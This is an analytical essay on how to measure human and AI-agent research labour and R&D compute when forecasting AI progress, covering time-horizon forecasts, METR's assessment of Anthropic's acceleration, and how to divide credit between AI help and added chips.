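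These are the API list prices that outside customers pay, so they don't show what the agents cost OpenAI to run. Spending can also rise because researchers switch to a more expensive model, and OpenAI's records of running time suggest that something like this happened. In mid-August, its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human research labour. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian article on the November update, gives a later figure of 5.7. Running time therefore grew about 1.8-fold, while median spending grew up to fourfold. This comparison is rough because it compares an average with a median, but it shows how much the growth of AI labour depends on the unit.

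### Converting agents into researchers

To add AI labour to human labour, a forecaster needs to know how many human researchers the AI agents are equivalent to. Three common approaches are to count what the agents use (tokens, money or running time), estimate how much time they save, and measure what people produce with them.

AI costs are easy to convert into researcher time. If a researcher costs $600,000 a year for 250 working days, a day costs $2,400, the same as the median researcher's agents cost per day in October. By this method, those agents count as one additional researcher. But if OpenAI halved its list prices, the same work would count as only half a researcher. The cost-share argument also works poorly here, because researchers who don't pay for their tokens have little reason to stop before additional tokens become worthless.

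Running time gives much larger numbers. At 5.7 agent-days per human day, each OpenAI researcher would have almost six AI colleagues. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were running at any moment on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If they ran around the clock, they would work the equivalent of 90,000 eight-hour shifts per day. Running time counts an agent's hours equally whether it is waiting for a test to finish, repeating another agent's mistake, or finding a better training method.

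Time saved is closer to what a forecaster wants, but the speed-up depends on which tasks you count. Suppose a researcher spends four hours a day on coding and four on thinking, and agents then make coding ten times as fast. The old day's work now takes 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8. If the researcher then does more coding, so that it still fills four hours, the new day's work would take 44 hours without agents, a speed-up of 5.5. The gain in useful research lies somewhere in between, because the researcher wouldn't have thought much of the extra code worth writing at the old speed.

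People are also poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed that the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but that doesn't make people better at estimating. METR (2026) raised this problem in May when it reviewed a survey of model use at Anthropic, and criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions.

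OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff a better question: what would they give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months? The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If 60 people with agents are as good as 100 without, the agents are worth 40 people, or 0.67 for each person who remains. That is about one-eighth of the figure based on running time.

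The two answers also imply a weight on compute. Suppose a team's research effort follows the Cobb–Douglas form and agents multiply it by *v*. Staff who are indifferent to both trades believe that

*v* × 0.6^(1−*w*) = 1 and *v* × 0.7^*w* = 1.

Solving these gives *w* = 0.59 and *v* = 1.23, so agents raise research effort by about 23%. The weight of 0.59 falls between the 0.45 and 0.67 of the earlier analyses. This is only a rough check on those analyses, because the weight comes from the median answers to two hypothetical questions and it is unclear whether staff counted the agents' own chips in their team's compute. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives an independent guess that AI progress would double if AI made researchers about five times as fast. That implies an elasticity of 0.43 for labour, close to the 0.41 from OpenAI's survey.

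Measuring output avoids relying on people's opinions, but the output that is easiest to count may be worth little. The Decoder reports, citing Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, that the company's engineers now produce eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Kwa, who works at METR, considers what such figures imply if code is useful only together with other work. If engineers originally spent half their time on other work, and each piece of code still needs as much of it as before, even instant coding could only double their output. For an eightfold rise, they must have spent at least seven-eighths of their time coding. Otherwise, much of the new code must need less thought than the old, and is probably worth less. Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with his modelling.

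Experiment counts are no better as a measure of labour. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but the company's compute had also grown, and more compute allows more experiments even without any AI labour.

Completed tasks are a more promising measure. OpenAI estimates that agents succeeded on their own at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. At these rates, handing agents 100 three-hour tasks would save people 138 hours of work instead of 69, minus the time they spend checking results and dealing with failures. The success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves models, so the average can change just because the mix of tasks does. Staff may also give agents harder work as the agents improve.

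Benchmarks keep tasks fixed, but METR (2026) observed in July that most AI research benchmarks have no human baseline, or only a score for people who worked for 8 or 40 hours. Agents may also do well on textbook problems but contribute nothing to the highly optimised methods that frontier developers use. The most useful series would probably combine a fixed sample of real tasks, to measure growth, with OpenAI's trade-off question, asked once or twice a year to check the level.

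### Counting each chip once

A forecaster who counts AI agents as labour has to subtract the chips that run them from R&D compute to avoid counting those chips twice. In the made-up company below, a growing share of R&D compute runs agents.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All R&D compute | 100 | 200 | 2.0-fold |
| Compute for agents | 5 | 60 | 12-fold |
| Remaining R&D compute | 95 | 140 | 1.5-fold |
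| Human researchers | 100 | 130 | 1.3-fold |
| Agents, in researcher-equivalents | 5 | 90 | 18-fold |
| Humans and agents together | 105 | 220 | 2.1-fold |

With equal weights on compute and labour, research effort grows by the square root of the product of the two growth factors. Combining the remaining compute with all labour gives 1.76-fold growth. Combining all R&D compute with all labour gives 2.05-fold growth, because it counts the agents' chips twice, as compute and as labour. A forecaster who used the 2.05-fold figure would overestimate the effort behind each unit of progress, and so estimate too low an *r*.

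A measure can avoid double counting by counting each chip-hour once, according to how it was used. If the chip-hour ran an agent on work that a researcher would otherwise have done, the measure should convert it into labour and subtract it from compute. Chip-hours used to run experiments stay in compute, even if an agent designed and started the experiment. Rollouts and synthetic data also count as compute. An agent that writes the problems for those rollouts is doing a researcher's job, so the chip-hours it uses count as labour.

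If agents' work counts as labour, the cost of running them must count towards labour's weight. Suppose a company spends $60 million on compute for experiments, $10 million on running agents and $30 million on wages. Under the cost-share argument, compute gets a weight of 0.6 and labour 0.4. Counting the agents' cost as compute would change the weights to 0.7 and 0.3.

The amount to subtract is the compute the agents used. If running them costs OpenAI a third of its list price, $2,400 of daily use represents $800 of compute. If a company doesn't publish enough to make this correction, it is safer to keep all R&D compute on the compute side and count only humans as labour. In the example, this gives growth of 1.61-fold, which is too low but closer to 1.76 than the double-counted figure is.

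## Two recent analyses in which the choice of inputs changes the result

Leaving researchers out of the input barely changes one of the main forecasts of AI time horizons. But in a recent estimate of how much AI speeds up its own development, counting extra R&D compute separately can cut the share attributed to AI from about 80% to less than half.

### Deriving horizon growth from compute growth

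The forecast by Whitfill and colleagues starts from two equations:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^φ × *E*^λ

Here *Y* is the 50% time horizon, *C* is training compute, *E* is experiment compute and *A* is the algorithmic multiplier. *F* can be any smooth function. The second line is the idea production function, with experiment compute as the only kind of research effort.

In continuous growth rates, the first equation becomes

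growth of *Y* = γ × (growth of *C* + growth of *A*)

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. In the long run, the second equation makes *A* grow *r* times as fast as *E*, where *r* is λ/(1−φ). Putting this into the line above gives

growth of *Y* = γ × (growth of *C* + *r* × growth of *E*)

If training and experiments each take a fixed share of R&D compute, both grow at the same rate as R&D compute, *g*. Then

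growth of *Y* = γ × (1 + *r*) × *g*

If γ and *r* are constant, halving *g* halves the horizon's growth rate. The evidence for a constant γ is that the horizon and OpenAI's R&D compute both grew at steady rates from about 2018 to 2025. The paper estimates γ at 0.454 and cites 0.95 for *r*, which makes γ × (1 + *r*) about 0.89. The observed ratio of the two growth rates was close to 1, since OpenAI's compute and time horizon rose at nearly the same slope on a logarithmic chart.

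The result depends on several assumptions:

- Compute limits algorithmic progress and labour doesn't. This rules out a software-only intelligence explosion from the start.
- Algorithmic progress adjusts quickly when compute growth changes. The paper calculates that half the adjustment takes only months.
- There is no delay between obtaining compute and having a better model.
- Training and experiments keep fixed shares of R&D compute.
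- γ stays the same after 2025.

An appendix gives the error in the simple formula when the shares of compute going to training and experiments change. If training takes 10% of R&D compute, and in one year training compute triples while experiment compute quadruples, the formula overstates horizon growth by about 10%. According to the appendix, the error also disappears if developers divide compute in proportion to the returns from each use. With *r* at 0.95, that would mean a nearly even split, but the assumed training share in another appendix is only a tenth.

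The compute series is rough. It comes from OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates, and leaves out the cost of serving users. Converting dollars into operations required guesses about which chips OpenAI used, what they cost and how heavily it used them.

### A test on Llama and Qwen models

If γ is constant, models that share algorithms but differ in training compute should lie on a straight line when horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales. Families with different algorithms should have lines with the same slope. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, since the models within each family differ mainly in size.

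They inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks and measured Llama's directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They fitted one slope to all 30 points, with a separate intercept for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope accounted for 91% of the variation left after the intercepts.

The lines flattened at the top, perhaps because Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same text. A very large model needs more text to make full use of its compute. Replacing actual compute with the least compute that would have reached the same training loss (the model's error at predicting text) raised the figure to 95%. A curve that bends downwards did slightly better, at 97%.

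This is decent evidence about training compute over a roughly 10,000-fold range. But the algorithms within each family never changed, so it doesn't test the more disputed assumption that experiment compute alone determines how fast algorithms improve.

### Seven years of delay

The forecast multiplies OpenAI's projected compute growth by the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth. The projections end in 2030, and the forecast then extends the 2029–2030 growth rate. It assumes that compute per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate.

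The delay for month-long tasks rises from about four years at 50% reliability to about seven at 80%. The 80% horizon is shorter, so more of its doublings happen after compute growth has slowed. Suppose that in 2028 the doubling time rises from 7 months to 21, so that each remaining doubling takes 14 months longer. A target two doublings away would then be reached 28 months late, and one six doublings away would be reached seven years late.

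METR measured a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. If a month of work is about 170 hours, the 50% horizon would have to double fewer than four times to reach a month, and the 80% horizon about seven times.

The delays get longer if γ falls as models grow, and the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is weak evidence that it does. Under the downward-bending curve, models reach a week-long horizon at 50% reliability seven years late instead of two.

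### Adding researchers

In the variant by Whitfill and colleagues that counts human researchers, where halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45%,

growth of *A* = *r* × [(1−*a*) × growth of *E* + *a* × growth of labour]

where *a* is labour's weight. They use 0.67 for *a* and assume that OpenAI's staff keep growing 1.6-fold a year. If R&D compute grows 3.3-fold a year, the same as a horizon that doubles every seven months, these numbers give a cut of about 42%. The 0.67 may really belong to compute, since OpenAI seems to spend more on research compute than on staff. With the weights swapped, the cut is 46%.

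Labour matters so little here because training compute raises the horizon without help from researchers, and because staff numbers grow much more slowly than compute. According to the paper, a company short of money would probably slow its hiring too, which would bring the cut back towards 50%.

AI labour could change this result. If humans and agents together supplied five times as much labour each year, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 30% with a labour weight of 0.67, and by 40% with a weight of 0.33. Labour could offset the compute slowdown by at most this much, because agents also need chips. A forecaster can therefore leave researchers out while most of them are human, but doing so becomes risky once agents do much of the work.

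### When deployment takes more of the chips

This forecast uses R&D compute as its input, so a forecaster who knows only a company's total compute must also predict what share will go to R&D. Suppose total compute triples every year for three years and the horizon grows in exact proportion to R&D compute.

| | Research share stays at 50% | Research share falls from 50% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of total compute | 27-fold | 27-fold |
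| Growth of R&D compute | 27-fold | 16-fold |
| Growth of time horizon | 27-fold | 16-fold |
| Average doubling time | 7.6 months | 9.0 months |

Such a fall is plausible because OpenAI's research share appears to have dropped in 2025. The same problem could affect the paper's own forecast. The paper excludes inference from its historical series, but describes its projections only as OpenAI's compute spending. If those projections include chips for serving users, and serving users takes a growing share of the spending, the delays will be longer than seven years.

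### The forecast against 2026 measurements

The projected slowdown starts around 2028, so the forecast for 2026 still follows the old seven-month doubling. OpenAI's models have stayed fairly close to it. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of just under 4 hours in November 2025. From there, the forecast implies about 5.3 hours by February 2026, when GPT-5.3-Codex reached 6.5 hours. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours the same month, more than twice the forecast. But three months is too short to settle much, and single measurements are uncertain.

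The longer trend is harder to reconcile with the model. The post *METR Time Horizons* (2026) puts recent horizon growth at about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold in METR's earlier estimate. If the ratio between horizon growth and compute growth had stayed the same, R&D compute would also have had to grow about tenfold a year, far more than the available estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic.

*METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable fraction of compute spending. Developers began with little reinforcement learning, so they could expand it much faster than their total R&D compute. If this explains the faster growth, even R&D compute was too broad an input for those years. Alternatively, AI may have begun to supply a substantial amount of research labour, which the main version of the forecast leaves out.

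### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR investigated that possibility from inside Anthropic. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

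According to extracts quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the team could see benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, spending on agents, and internal surveys. It also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive and could redact the public report.

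METR submitted about 100 pages and had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on material Anthropic redacted. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster.

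The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch's capabilities index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace.

The unreleased models affect this figure. An earlier estimate in one of Anthropic's system cards, which did not include the newest internal models, was about 1.7. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of the unreleased models, codenamed Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October.

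Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says the last figure may be lower because scores for Anthropic's earlier models are too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* adds that the index may overstate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

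Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

### How much of the acceleration METR attributes to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If progress has doubled in speed, the guess implies that without AI's contribution it would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025.

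Little public evidence supports the 80%. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Interviews and surveys are consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, though METR finds them hard to interpret. In informal Slack polls, staff who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR's actual reasons for the attribution are redacted, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

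The finding on training compute is hard to explain with a model that counts only compute. Suppose that, in Whitfill and colleagues' equation, training and experiment compute used to grow at the same rate, *g*, and *r* is 0.95. Effective compute, *A* × *C*, would then have grown at 1.95*g*. Doubling that rate without faster growth in training compute would require experiment compute to grow at about 3*g*. If *g* corresponds to 3.3-fold growth a year, that is nearly 40-fold growth a year. There is no sign of such growth in Anthropic's spending, so if the rate of progress doubled, some other input must have contributed.

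Cotra calculates how much research labour would have to increase for AI labour alone to double the pace of capability progress. Some of that progress comes from larger training runs, so if training compute grew no faster, algorithmic progress would have to more than double its pace. If each had supplied half of past progress, the pace of algorithmic progress would have to triple. Researchers are also limited by experiments, so if labour and experiment compute have equal weights, tripling that pace through labour alone takes 3², or nine, times as much labour.

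Under a range of assumptions, Cotra gets an initial speed-up of four to nine times. She raises this to about tenfold because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and notes that this is close to the 12-fold productivity gain that staff reported. But all of these numbers depend on the assumption that experiment compute stayed on its old path. If Anthropic had also tripled its experiment compute relative to that path, a threefold gain in labour would have been enough to triple algorithmic progress at the start.

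### Tadepalli's arithmetic

Three weeks after METR's report, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to add that compute. Researchers who produce ideas faster need more chips to test them. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

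Suppose AI makes researchers *k* times as productive. Each extra chip becomes more useful, because more good ideas are waiting for a test. As the company adds chips, the benefit of the next one falls, and it returns to its old level when R&D compute has also grown *k*-fold. If chips still cost the same and progress is still worth the same, the company should stop there. Software progress then speeds up by

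*k*^0.55 × *k*^0.45 = *k*

If *k* is 2, the extra labour alone would make progress 1.46 times as fast, the extra compute alone would make it 1.37 times as fast, and both together would make it twice as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%.

Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, gives the last step. He applies the split to the 80% that METR credits to AI:

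| Cause | Calculation | Part of the acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| AI making researchers more productive | 0.55 × 80% | 44% |
| R&D compute added in response | 0.45 × 80% | 36% |
| Unexplained | | 20% |

Barlark also quotes interviews in METR's report that support the mechanism. One researcher described being able to "spam 10 ideas", and another said that code was no longer a bottleneck and that only ideas and compute were.

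The calculation assumes that METR's 80% includes the effect of the added compute. If METR had already removed that effect, dividing the 80% would remove it a second time. METR says its full analysis estimated the contributions of compute, data and algorithmic progress, but the public version doesn't make clear whether the 80% includes that effect. According to Tadepalli, METR makes only two relevant statements about compute. It rules out faster growth in training compute, and it reports no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next 12 months. Neither statement shows whether Anthropic had increased its experiment compute faster than before.

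### If extra chips cost more

Tadepalli acknowledges that extra compute probably becomes more expensive as a company adds more, because the company must buy new chips at short notice or take existing ones from training and customers. The table shows how this changes his result when AI doubles researchers' productivity.

| Cost of the next chip, each time R&D compute doubles | Growth of R&D compute | AI's part of the joint gain | AI's part of the whole acceleration |
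|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 2.0-fold | 55% | 44% |
| Rises 1.5-fold | 1.4-fold | 72% | 57% |
| Rises 2-fold | 1.3-fold | 78% | 62% |
| Rises 2.4-fold | 1.2-fold | 80% | 64% |

The last column is below half only if the cost rises by less than about 15% with each doubling. That condition is hard to meet because Anthropic pays more for short-term capacity. The company also buys capacity so far ahead that much of the compute it used in 2026 must have been ordered before anyone knew how helpful the new models would be.

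Tadepalli answers both points. According to Barlark, Tadepalli calculates that the cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling for AI to get 80%. That is close to the 2.4 in the table, but his 80% is AI's share of the joint gain. He would also be "shocked" if leading developers did not constantly adjust how they divide their compute. For AI to get 80%, Anthropic would need to have made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year.

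The result also depends on the formula. If labour and compute are complements, a company has even more reason to buy chips when its researchers speed up. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share then stays under 75% even if the cost quadruples with each doubling, whereas Greenblatt's formula would attribute 85% of the joint gain to AI. A labour weight of 0.9 would help METR's case by raising AI's share of the whole acceleration to 72% with constant chip costs. But Tadepalli points to Epoch AI's estimates that developers spend less on research staff than on R&D compute, which makes such a high weight unlikely.

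### Checking the argument against Anthropic's spending

Tadepalli infers the extra compute from what a sensible company would do. Anthropic's published accounts allow a rough check if we compare its R&D compute with the old trend. A company whose R&D compute has always quadrupled each year needs more than another quadrupling to speed up its progress, because ideas also get harder to find.

Anthropic's total compute spending grew about 4.1-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, and its spending on research and internal use grew 4.9-fold in the year to the first half of 2026. If research spending had previously grown at the same rate as the total, it ended that year at about 1.2 times the level implied by the earlier trend. With a weight of 0.45 on compute, that increase makes software progress 8% faster. But if AI made researchers twice as productive, Tadepalli's argument requires a 37% gain from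 compute.

The gap may have widened later in 2026. In the third quarter, total spending was about 4.8 times its level a year earlier. If the research share had kept rising at the pace in the half-year accounts, research spending would have been 1.5 times the trend, for a gain of about 20%. Higher prices for short-term capacity would reduce this figure. But if Anthropic's research share fell between 2023 and 2025 as it gained customers, the old trend in research spending was lower and compute contributed more.

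These figures suggest that extra R&D compute mattered, but less than Tadepalli's central case implies. AI's share could also be below METR's 80%, because that number is a guess.

### Credit when one input responds to another

Even with perfect data on labour and compute, people could disagree about how to divide the credit for progress between them. If AI doubles researchers' productivity, the company doubles its R&D compute in response, and software progress doubles as a result, AI's share of the credit depends on which alternative scenario is used for comparison.

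| Alternative | Speed of software progress | Part of the acceleration lost |
|---|---|---|
| The company keeps the added chips but loses the AI | 1.37 | 63% |
| The company keeps the AI but loses the added chips | 1.46 | 54% |
| The AI never existed, so the company never added the chips | 1.00 | 100% |

The first two losses add up to more than 100% because each input makes the other more valuable. Tadepalli's 55% and 45% divide this overlap according to the weights. This division is a convenient convention, but no experiment could show that it is correct.

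Greenblatt's approach counts only AI's effect on labour. Redwood Research defines a fourfold "serial labor acceleration" as AI help that a company would be willing to give up entirely if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour. The company's chips stay the same in this swap, so the gain from buying more chips is counted separately.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also separates the two. In Cotra's summary, the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration is met when overall progress is twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase plausibly comes from AI automating research and not from faster growth in compute or other inputs. Read strictly, compute that Anthropic added because of AI would not count towards the threshold. In the example above, software progress would have doubled, but AI's direct effect would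 be only 1.46-fold.

Anthropic has not publicly explained how it treats such compute. In its August risk report, the company said AI was speeding up its research but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Because these estimates are so close to 2, whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold could depend on how added compute is treated.

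When explaining why progress sped up, it makes sense to credit AI with the compute that Anthropic added because of AI. But Anthropic had other reasons to buy chips. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, which gives it more money for compute. Chips that it would have bought with this money anyway should be credited to compute rather than to AI, even though the money came from selling AI.

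The second row of the table is the relevant one for a regulator who can limit chips. Tadepalli concludes that his result favours rules that restrict R&D compute, since returning compute to its old path would remove about half the acceleration in his central case. The spending figures imply that removing only the recent excess would have a smaller effect. A stricter limit could push compute well below the old path and would also leave fewer chips for running AI agents.

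Forecasters need to know the weight of each input and how compute responds to AI, not how to divide the credit between them. If the company in the example always adds compute in proportion to AI's help, fitting software progress against either R&D compute or researchers' productivity alone gives a slope of 1, although their separate effects are 0.45 and 0.55. Both fits are accurate while the two inputs rise together. But if researchers became twice as productive again and the company couldn't get more chips, progress would speed up by 46%, whereas the fit on compute would predict no further speed-up and the fit on productivity would predict a doubling.
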